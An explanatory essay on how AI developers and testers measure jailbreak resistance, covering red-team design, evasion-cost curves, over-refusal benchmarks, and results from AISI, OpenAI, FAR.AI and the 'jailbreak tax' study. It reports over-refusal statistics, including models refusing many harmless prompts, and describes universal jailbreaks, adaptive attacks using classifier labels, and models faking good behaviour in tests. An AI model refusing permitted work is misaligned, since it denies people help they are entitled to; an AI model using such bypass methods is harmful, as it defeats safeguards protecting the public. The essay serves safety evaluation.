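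### Hiring, paying and briefing the red team

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are better at bypassing safeguards than the novices they represent. The developer in their paper hires contractors with a record of such work and also runs a public competition, which brings in people with different ideas. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they uncover. Competitors earn money only for requests they get the model to answer.

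None of the contractors should own shares in the developer or profit from the release, because they would gain from failing to bypass the safeguards. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest from getting bored and putting in less effort. This could remove the wrong people, since someone pursuing an unusual idea may have no results for weeks.

The bonus has to reward red-teamers for behaving like real attackers. If it depends only on the number of answers, they will send thousands of conspicuous requests that would get an ordinary user banned. In this design, red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test but lose time for every ban they would have received, at a rate the developer measures separately.

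Researchers disagree about how much access the red team should have. Clymer and colleagues give it at least the information and resources a novice would have, including a cash budget, other AI models and any bypasses that are for sale. Wang and colleagues, who put more weight on realism, argue that tests of a hosted model should limit the number of queries, because the developer can ban an attacker or patch the flaw.

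When testers get more access than real attackers would have, a failed attack is better evidence of safety, but a successful one is weaker evidence of danger because an attacker without that access might have failed. A developer arguing for release therefore needs a test that gives this extra access, while a critic trying to show that a product is unsafe does better with a test that gives only realistic access.

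A developer can also spoil the evidence after the test by training its safeguards on the red team's prompts. If the same people then repeat the test, they will have less success because their favourite methods no longer work, but someone who uses different methods may get past the safeguards as easily as before. Clymer and colleagues forbid such training except through the routine patching that also runs in the deployed product. A developer can still fix known flaws, but it should then repeat the test with people whose ideas did not go into the fix.

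### Grading the answers

Early tests often looked for phrases such as "sorry" and counted any answer containing one as a refusal. But a model may refuse in its first paragraph and comply in its second, as Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTRESS*, a set of test prompts from the data company Scale AI.

Clymer and colleagues instead grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model would give. A red-teamer may combine parts of several answers into one submission, and moves on to another request once the grade is high enough. The scale separates bypasses that produce useful answers from those that produce only vague or watered-down advice, which matters because some bypasses also make the model's answers worse.

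A grade of 1 doesn't mean that the answer works, because a safeguarded model that makes the same mistake as the helpful-only model still gets full marks. Partial grades can also mislead. An answer with 70 percent of the information might be nearly as useful as a complete one, or it might be worthless because the attacker couldn't work out the missing part alone.

The rules for submitting answers also affect the result. Clymer and colleagues compare three options.

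| Rule for submissions | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Red-teamers don't know the correct answer, and lose heavily for each wrong submission | Closest to real life, where a wrong answer costs an attacker time, but it fails if red-teamers already know the subject |
| They don't know the answer, but may submit without penalty once every five minutes | Easier than real life, because the grades tell them when the model is wrong |
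| They know the answer in advance | Easiest of all, and it still works with experts, but the grader must catch anyone who feeds the answer to the model and has it repeated |

They use the second option for their main example and report that Anthropic used it in a public bounty. A developer could report a large improvement in robustness just by moving from the third option to the first, without changing its safeguards, so a result means little unless the developer also publishes the rule.

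### Drawing the evasion-cost curve

The test produces a curve for each red-teamer that plots the number of requests answered against the time that person spent trying to evade the safeguards. Suppose three red-teamers each spend 80 hours on a set of 20 requests, with the following invented results.

| Hours spent | Requests answered for A | For B | For C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
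| 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 8 |

A and B have to work out a new approach for each request. C does the same for 60 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets 15 more answers in the last 20 hours, or one every 80 minutes.

If the developer had stopped the test after 60 hours, C's results would have looked exactly like A's. Extending all three curves in straight lines would have given an average of about 3 answers by hour 80, but the real average was 8. Developers have to extrapolate, because real attackers may keep going for months and few red teams do, but they can't tell from a steady curve how close someone is to a discovery. Clymer and colleagues think this is a good reason to test continuously, and recommend more cautious extrapolation for developers that test only from time to time.

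The developer in the paper combines its curves into a single function that gives the probability of getting each number of answers in any amount of time. The paper doesn't give a formula for combining them, and the result depends heavily on the method.

| How the developer combines the curves | Time to get ten answers |
|---|---|
| Averages them, then extends the last stretch of the average | 87 hours |
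| Keeps them separate, extending A's and B's at their usual pace | 69 hours for C, 200 for A and 400 for B |
| Assumes that everyone has C's method | 13 hours for anyone |

The average of 87 hours describes none of the three people. It is better to keep their curves separate and assume the next attacker is equally likely to resemble any of them. This gives a one-in-three chance of success in under two weeks of full-time work, although an estimate based on three people is little more than a guess.

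The last row matters most if methods spread. Once C's jailbreak is public, A and B can use it without matching C's skill, so their own slow results no longer affect the estimate. A developer that expects methods to spread should therefore report its best red-teamer's result alongside the average. Someone outside the team may be better, so even that result isn't an upper limit.

The best result can also be too pessimistic if the developer finds and fixes the flaw quickly. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak can go through the whole request set in a day or two, while a real attacker would have to stop between questions to do the work. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that patches its product every 24 hours. In the test, it patches after every three answers, because its experts judge that a novice couldn't use more than three a day.

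Patching a bypass during the test is fair only if the developer would have noticed it in real use. Unlike attackers, red-teamers hand in their successful answers. If the developer patches every bypass they submit, the test measures how well the developer responds to being told about a flaw. The developer should therefore patch only the bypasses that the product's own monitors would have caught or that someone would have reported.

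### Four forms of test

Besides expert red-teamers and a public competition, developers use fixed question sets and programs that automatically search for bypasses.

| Form of test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Whether one model or version resists the same prompts better than another | How well a model resists someone who changes approach after a refusal |
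| Expert red team | How much skilled effort a bypass takes, and where the safeguards failed | What people with other ideas or much more time would find |
| Public bounty | Whether anyone in a large and varied group will find and report a bypass for the money on offer | How hard people tried, or whether someone found a bypass and kept it |
| Automated search | How often known kinds of attack succeed over a great many variations | How well a model resists kinds of attack that the program doesn't try |

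Of the four, only fixed sets make it easy to compare companies, because everyone can run the same prompts. But once a set is public, developers can train on it. Most sets also consist of single messages, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to withstand single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable over a longer conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards the changing interaction between an expert and the model as a key element of red-teaming, and a fixed set does not include that interaction.

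Bounties bring in far more people than a developer could hire, and can continue after release. But they provide poor data for evasion-cost curves, because the developer doesn't know how many hours people spent before giving up. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguards may be strong or the reward may be too small. Someone who finds a valuable bypass can also sell it elsewhere. To address this, the developer described by Clymer and colleagues buys bypasses on the black market whenever a novice could afford them.

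Automated search is the only form of testing that comes close to the number of attempts the public makes. Shah and colleagues describe programs that search for text that makes a model comply, including some that developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. If a program finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the program may just be bad at searching. Researchers with full access to an image classifier can still easily find inputs that fool it, despite a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers on robustness. Text is harder to search, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. Shah and colleagues therefore cite doubts about how anyone would check that a language model had become robust.

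The four forms work best in combination. Testers can start an automated search from a bypass found through the bounty, and may find that hundreds of variations also work. They can then use a fixed set to check that the flaw hasn't returned in later versions of the model.

### Counting the harmless requests refused

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all of these tests, so testers also need to measure false positives, the harmless requests that the safeguards block.

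Because nearly all users are harmless, even a small false-positive rate affects many people. Imagine that a model gets a million biology questions a day, 100 of them from attackers. One filter blocks 95 of the attackers' questions and 0.1 percent of everyone else's, or about 1,000. A stricter one blocks 99 of the attackers' questions and 5 percent of the rest, or about 50,000. The stricter filter scores better on a robustness test, but it blocks about 49,000 more harmless questions to stop four more dangerous ones. A developer might accept that for biological weapons. More likely, complaints would push it to loosen the filter after release, and the published robustness score would no longer apply to the filter in use.

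Knight and colleagues test models with both harmful and harmless prompts. Expert red-teamers wrote 500 prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards in three areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a laboratory protocol for a chemical weapon, and the harmless one is a request for a protocol for aspirin.

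For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the tested model's response, such as whether it gives specific quantities. Three AI models from different companies answer each question, and the majority answer counts. The response's harm score is the share of questions answered "yes", and the tested model's risk score is the average harm score over all harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses. The AI judges agreed with human graders about 89 percent of the time.

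The researchers tested 26 models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, but also the highest over-refusal score, refusing 22 percent of harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4 percent of harmless prompts but had a risk score of 66. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 22 and refused only 5 percent of harmless prompts, so many developers would prefer its balance to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, despite the higher risk score.

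DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score of the 26 models, 78, and hardly ever refused a harmless prompt. The paper's abstract gives the model's over-refusal rate as 0.06 percent, which is impossible with 500 prompts, but the detailed results give 0.60 percent, or three refusals. An attacker who could send each prompt to whichever model gave the most harmful answer would have reached a risk score of 89.

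FORTRESS is a fixed set of single messages, so it has the weaknesses of that format, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers lacked the specialist knowledge of real attackers. If the aspirin example is typical, the harmless prompts are also a problem because they are far from any prohibited subject. Scientists who work on dangerous viruses or toxins ask questions much closer to those subjects, and probably get refusals far more often than the over-refusal scores suggest. GovAI asks developers to publish false-positive rates along with a breakdown of safeguard performance by biological risk category. Such reports would be more useful if the harmless prompts came from these scientists.

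### Planning for what happens after release

The fourth step is a plan to repeat the assessment as new attacks and scaffolding appear. They don't appear on a schedule, so a yearly test would miss most of them.

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps its red team working for as long as the model is available. Members can spend months on one idea, and they follow social media and black markets as an attacker might. When the evidence suggests that risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers call this deadline arbitrary. A month would be far too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, but it may be enough if an attacker would still need months of practical work.

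### Attacking the argument for release

In the last step, the developer combines its evidence and its plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirement. The AI Security Institute recommends that outside parties review this justification and that the developer publish a version with sensitive details removed.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this justification to direct further tests. Their procedure starts with a detailed argument for why the safeguards would reduce the risk enough. The developer then identifies the argument's key assumptions and has a red team look for flaws in them, instead of attacking the model without a specific target. They call this a misuse stress test. The red team can come from inside or outside the company, but it should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because builders tend to overlook the same problems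 in testing that they overlooked in building.

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example makes several assumptions that a red team could challenge this way. It assumes that the request set represents the path to harm, so a new group of biologists could look for a route the set leaves out. It assumes that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the product, which someone could check by running successful and failed attacks from the test on the live service. It also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues accepted this in 2025 partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That may change as models improve, so the developer has to check it again for each new model.

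This approach directs the red team's limited time to the assumptions whose failure would most damage the case for release. Finding a route to harm that the request set omits may invalidate the whole set, so it is more useful than finding a tenth way to extract a minor fact. The approach's main weakness is that people can only attack assumptions that someone has noticed, and the most dangerous ones may have gone unnoticed, so some open-ended red-teaming is still necessary.

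The justification must also cover how cautious the test should be overall. Clymer and colleagues lean towards caution at many points. For example, they use skilled red-teamers, who can choose their requests freely and make submissions without penalty. They recognize that too many such choices can raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit. A developer whose safeguards fail such a test may have a dangerous product or an overly strict test, and can find out which only by relaxing one choice at a time and measuring again. Because the developer has an interest in blaming the test, outside review is most valuable when the first result is bad.

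## What tests of released models have found

In early 2025, Anthropic published the design of its Constitutional Classifiers, the kind of filter it put around Claude Opus 4 that May. The paper's title includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". It is hard to learn much from such a total, because it combines the hours of people whose skill varied widely, and much of the time may have gone into ideas that had no chance of working. Failed attacks in Anthropic's public bounty were somewhat better evidence, because its lenient rule for submissions made attacks easier than in real use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of today's best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered systems like this one and OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent.

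The time a skilled attacker needs to find a working method is more informative than total hours, and AISI has measured it across model generations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, at least for certain categories of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) gives times consistent with this ratio, with some models going from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

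AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, but the protection was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. This gap would make sense if developers built filters for biological weapons and relied on the model's own refusals for most other subjects. Safeguards on open-weight models were 15 times easier to bypass than those on closed models.

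Davies also reports almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability scores accounting for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak, and have to work on its safeguards separately.

### Six hours with GPT-5.5

In spring 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards to stop the public from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step requests in which the model acts as an agent.

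OpenAI then made several updates to its safety system, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration held up because the deployed version had a configuration problem. The updates may well have stopped the particular jailbreak AISI had found, but only another round of attacks could show whether they would have kept the same testers out for another six hours or longer.

Safeguards may have kept improving, even though six hours is close to the seven that Davies reports for some models of 2025. The two figures may concern different subjects, and attackers also get better with practice. If AISI's team had become twice as fast since 2025, an unchanged time would mean the safeguards had become about twice as hard to break.

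### OpenAI's search for bypasses in GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 model family more heavily than any earlier release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers the flagship model, Sol, and two smaller models. For Sol and one of the smaller models, the company added activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and a separate check determines whether to block it.

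OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it thinks serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, during which the model runs tools and acts on the results. Finding a new jailbreak for every turn would take the attacker more effort and make the model's work worse. With a jailbreak that keeps working, the attacker can let the model continue on its own.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on a single A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks. It then tried the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks the model completed despite all the safeguards. This measure is demanding because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer but fails halfway through a task gets no credit.

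| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6 percent |
| Best jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0 percent |
| Best jailbreak, blocking on, before the fixes | 10.0 percent |
| Best jailbreak, blocking on, after the fixes | 0 percent |

An attacker who got the jailbreak past the filters would have had a model nearly as capable as one that wasn't jailbroken. Even before the fixes, the filters stopped about seven-eighths of the work that the jailbroken model could otherwise do. The final result of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had access to this attack when it built the fixes.

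Four private red-teaming organizations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. Unlike ordinary users, they could read the reasoning of the model that decides what to block and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. An attack counted as universal if it produced forbidden answers to multiple test requests, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. The company reports that it mitigated every finding before launch, but not how many findings there were or how long each took to find, so outsiders cannot use this work to plot how success in bypassing the safeguards changes with effort.

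AISI had similar grey-box access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. Over several rounds, it reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

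This is the most informative result in the system card. If each repair had blocked a whole class of attacks, testers should have taken longer to find a jailbreak each round and eventually failed to find one. OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took, so finding them may have become harder. But AISI's forecast suggests that its testers didn't think they were running out of ideas.

AISI's results also show that the size of an automated search is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of computing on its search, yet a few experts found new ways around its safeguards within hours. The experts may have had better ideas than the search programs, or learned more from watching the filters. OpenAI had also fixed what its search found, which may have pushed the experts towards methods that the search never tried.

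The jailbreaks that the card attributes to AISI were all in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's tests of the separate layers also suggest that its safeguards were weaker there than in biology. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitors caught 94.8 percent of dangerous biology conversations but only 80.6 percent of dangerous cybersecurity ones. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because a company checking its own network and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing.

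In biology, Sol's own refusals were slightly less reliable than those of GPT-5.5. It responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8 percent, but answered 98.9 percent of harmless advanced questions, up from 91.7 percent. Scientists would probably welcome that trade-off, and it may be reasonable as long as the filters catch what the model lets through. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because they also stop some harmless users, OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

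### The same attacks on four companies' models

AISI's results are hard to compare across companies because skilled testers change their attacks to suit each model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead ran the same set of attacks against models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer. Every attack was static, meaning it didn't change in response to the model's answers.

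Each attack had to get useful answers to harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the 72 requests in each domain were technical questions that gave no motive, and the other half were plainly malicious. To save money, the researchers first ran each attack on eight requests per domain. If at least half succeeded, they tried the attack on 24 others, and if half of those succeeded, they ran it on the full set. An attack that worked on at least 75 percent of a domain's 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

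| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46 and 1.8 percent. The two sets of attacks did well and badly against the same models in the same domains, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited weaknesses the random search had also found, but did so more effectively.

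The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreaks. Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's attacks had found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

FAR.AI calculates the $58 by dividing what it spent on random attacks by the number of jailbreaks they found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate the cost for someone who tests one combination at a time and runs about 100 requests on each promising one. They also correct for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. Calculated this way, a jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the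 domain. All these figures are fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the cost of accounts lost to bans.

Biology is an exception to the low prices for developing jailbreaks. According to the technical report for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the jailbreaks it found worked in only one domain. This contradicts FAR.AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

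Even the zero for biology is uncertain, because the automated grading missed many successful attacks. A response counted as a success only if three graders all passed it. When the researchers compared this method with human judgments of 600 responses, it rarely counted a failed attack as a success, but it missed 23.6 percent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent cutoff. The error is probably smaller for the strongest attacks, which tend to produce clear answers, and ten attacks did reach the cutoff on Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results are less reliable than the cyber results, where the grading missed 11 percent of successes.

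The grading errors are unlikely to explain the large differences between companies. In a random sample of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, human reviewers found no successes that the graders had missed. *Adversarial Tales* (2026), from F5 Labs, a security vendor with its own ranking, also reports a wide spread. In July 2026, the vendor's security scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, although the average performance of such models fell within a fairly narrow range. As with Davies's figures, a buyer can infer little about a company's safeguards from its skill at building models.

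Attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for their purpose. If Grok 4.5 can do what an attacker needs, Claude Fable 5's safeguards offer little protection against that person, however strong they are. Their strength matters more when only the best-defended models have the necessary ability.

### Refusals in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra. The company reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

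Some of this improvement may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI produced the fixed set of jailbreaks in Astra's system card using attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Sol would do badly on these prompts even if it were as robust as Astra to new attacks, and OpenAI says that its older models' low scores are expected. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize its training material, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker model whose output it had kept out of training.

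A second group of attackers could adapt their approach to Astra's answers over several messages. Astra failed this test if it gave unsafe help in even one of a series of attacks. It did better than earlier models. Because these attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, this result is stronger evidence of general improvement than the 91.5 percent figure.

These scores don't measure whether AISI could still find a universal jailbreak within hours. Astra should be harder to break with its production filters on than the scores suggest. But the attacks were automated, and AISI had broken the full system of safeguards around Sol even after OpenAI ran a large automated search. OpenAI also describes checking Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which guards against old flaws coming back.

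### Why FAR.AI found nothing on a model that AISI broke

AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round, but none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the same model qualified as a universal jailbreak. The table lists these two tests with the others.

| Tester and target | Access | Effort | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on models of 2025, from Davies | Open-weight and closed models | From 10 minutes to 7 hours on some models | A working jailbreak | Every system broken |
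| AISI on GPT-5.5, from The Decoder | Safeguards meant for public use | 6 hours | Success on every cyber request that OpenAI flagged | Universal jailbreak; final fix not verified |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | The developer's own | Over 700,000 chip hours | Cyber tasks completed despite all safeguards | 10 percent for the best attack, then 0 after fixes |
| Four private red teams on GPT-5.6, from OpenAI | Grey-box | More than a month | Forbidden answers to multiple requests | Number of findings not given; all mitigated before launch |
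| AISI on GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | Grey-box, with exact policy wording | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | A universal jailbreak | Found in every round, for cyber |
| Timm and colleagues on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary paid access | 1,500 static attacks on each | Success on 75 percent of a domain's requests | 448 and 249 universal jailbreaks |
| Timm and colleagues on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary paid access | 1,500 static attacks on each | Success on 75 percent of a domain's requests | None |
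| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | The model without production filters | A set of cyber jailbreak tests | Share of requests refused | 91.5 percent |

AISI's testers could use the classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning to learn from failed attempts, while FAR.AI's attacks stayed the same whatever the model answered. Timm and colleagues say that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, and that methods that adapt to the target can do better. They left out adaptive methods because running them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. In February 2026, AISI had announced an adaptive method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

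FAR.AI also used public techniques, though it adapted them instead of copying them. Developers read the same papers and forums and can still train their safeguards against the same ideas. An expert working on one model can develop a technique that no developer has seen.

The two testers also gave the model different tasks. FAR.AI sent messages through a plain chat connection and graded the replies, while some of AISI's jailbreaks kept the model working on long hacking tasks. A long task gives filters more chances to intervene, but each step may look like ordinary programming, and it is unclear which effect was larger here.

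Finally, AISI and FAR.AI tested different versions of Sol. AISI tested it before launch, and OpenAI then worked on the jailbreaks AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested it after launch, in the week of 13 July. I doubt that these fixes explain much of the difference in results, because they would have stopped FAR.AI's attacks only if those resembled AISI's. The results for GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern. AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours, while FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attacks.

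The ability to adapt is probably the main cause, but the published results can't separate its effect from that of the inside information. To do that, AISI would have to give some testers only an ordinary account and compare their times with those of testers who could see the classifier labels. The result would matter a great deal for estimating the risk from real attackers, who can adapt but can't see the labels.

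### What "none found" supports

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model, so it has good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common static attacks much better than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do. It even ran the two stronger models with less reasoning than they can use. This made it slightly easier for attacks to pass the first stage, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

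The result doesn't rule out a working attack, even among FAR.AI's own combinations. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, up to about 0.3 percent of the combinations could still be universal in a given domain. There are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 percent would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The figure of $14,200 comes from the same statistics. FAR.AI estimates a cost by dividing the cost of its search by the number of successes, adjusted for how reliable they are. When there are none, it divides by about three, the largest expected number of successes compatible with finding none at 95 percent confidence. The result is a lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI searched. If it had tested ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have risen to about $142,000 without any change to the model. The bound is also the same for biology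 on Grok 4.5 as for all five domains on Claude Fable 5, although the two models' safeguards are not equally strong.

A developer shouldn't quote $14,200 as the price of breaking its model, because the figure is a minimum only for someone who searches FAR.AI's combinations at random. An attacker with a better method may pay less. FAR.AI says that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible.

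Even taken at face value, the bound would not rule out the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, who has just under $30,000 to spend. To rule out that attacker, a developer would need a test in which people with at least that much money, several weeks and the freedom to adapt had tried and failed to bypass the safeguards. AISI's testers were free to adapt, and they often needed only hours to bypass GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

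## How much a successful bypass gives an attacker

An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, so Grok 4.5 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as Gemini 3.1 Pro just because FAR.AI found nearly twice as many universal jailbreaks on it. The harm depends on what the jailbreak provides, which can range from almost everything the model can do to a single task or poor answers. Finding a jailbreak can take a specialist weeks, though some circulate on public forums. A bypass gives an attacker nothing new if a search engine or another company's model offers the same help.

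The number of bypasses also depends on how much a developer tries to block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Someone who gets an answer to one of these requests has bypassed a safeguard but gained almost nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. If a developer widens its safety margin, researchers have more harmless tasks to unlock, so the number of reported bypasses may rise even as the model becomes harder to misuse.

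Anthropic rates most narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because they limit what an attacker can do. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs help with everything. But if a criminal can already carry out four of the five steps in a cyberattack, a bypass that helps only with the remaining step is as useful to them as a universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* also warns that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains.

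### Bypasses that make the answers worse

A bypass can make the model's answer worse. This effect is hard to measure with real weapons questions, because few people can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. Even an expert wouldn't know whether the bypass had made the instructions worse.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers and making models refuse them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 primary-school maths problems and a set of harder competition problems. They made Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse the subject either with a standing instruction, for all three sizes they tested, or by fine-tuning, for the two smaller sizes. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safeguards and reworded the maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the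 arithmetic. The model refused 92.8 percent of the reworded problems.

The researchers tried eight kinds of attack on these models. For each, they recorded how often the model gave an answer and how often that answer was right. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (B − J) / B

B is the original model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Refusals don't count towards J, so an attack that rarely works can still have a tax of zero.

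The middle-sized Llama model originally solved 93.9 percent of the primary-school problems. The most damaging attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request until the first one complies, removed 91 percent of that accuracy, leaving about 8 percent. On the hardest competition problems, the same attack removed more than 80 percent of the model's accuracy.

Learning to refuse had not made the model worse at maths. When the researchers countered the instruction to refuse with another instruction, the model regained its full accuracy. Undoing the refusals by fine-tuning, or by filling the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy therefore came from particular attacks, and attacks that got answers equally often could have very different taxes. The tax was not lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

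With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the attacks got answers more than 99 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 percent across the attacks. To check that odd wording wasn't the cause, Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model solved in this form. In one example, the model correctly worked out that one worker earned 20 kilograms more cargo than another. In the drug-trafficking version, the jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but the wrong answer, 7 kilograms.

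The biosecurity results may understate the damage because each question had four possible answers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still get about 25 percent right by guessing. The middle-sized Llama model started at 79.2 percent, so a total loss of knowledge would produce a tax of only about 68 percent.

An attack's success rate can therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of questions right when it isn't under attack. Attack A gets answers to 99 of 100 questions but has a tax of 90 percent, so about 9 answers are right and 90 are wrong. Attack B gets only 20 answers but has no tax, so 18 are right. B is more useful to the attacker, but a test that counts answers would rank A far higher. B's failures are also mostly refusals, which the attacker can see and retry, while A's failures look like real answers.

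A model's wrong answers offer less protection when the attacker can easily check them. Someone who asks for a program can run it and find out within seconds that it doesn't work, but someone who follows a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks and may not learn which step was wrong.

To interpret a jailbroken model's poor answers, graders need to compare them with the helpful-only model's answers.

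| | Useful answers after the jailbreak | Useful answers from the helpful-only model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 32 | The jailbreak unlocked nearly everything the model can do |
| Model Y | 30 | 80 | A better jailbreak could make the model much more dangerous |

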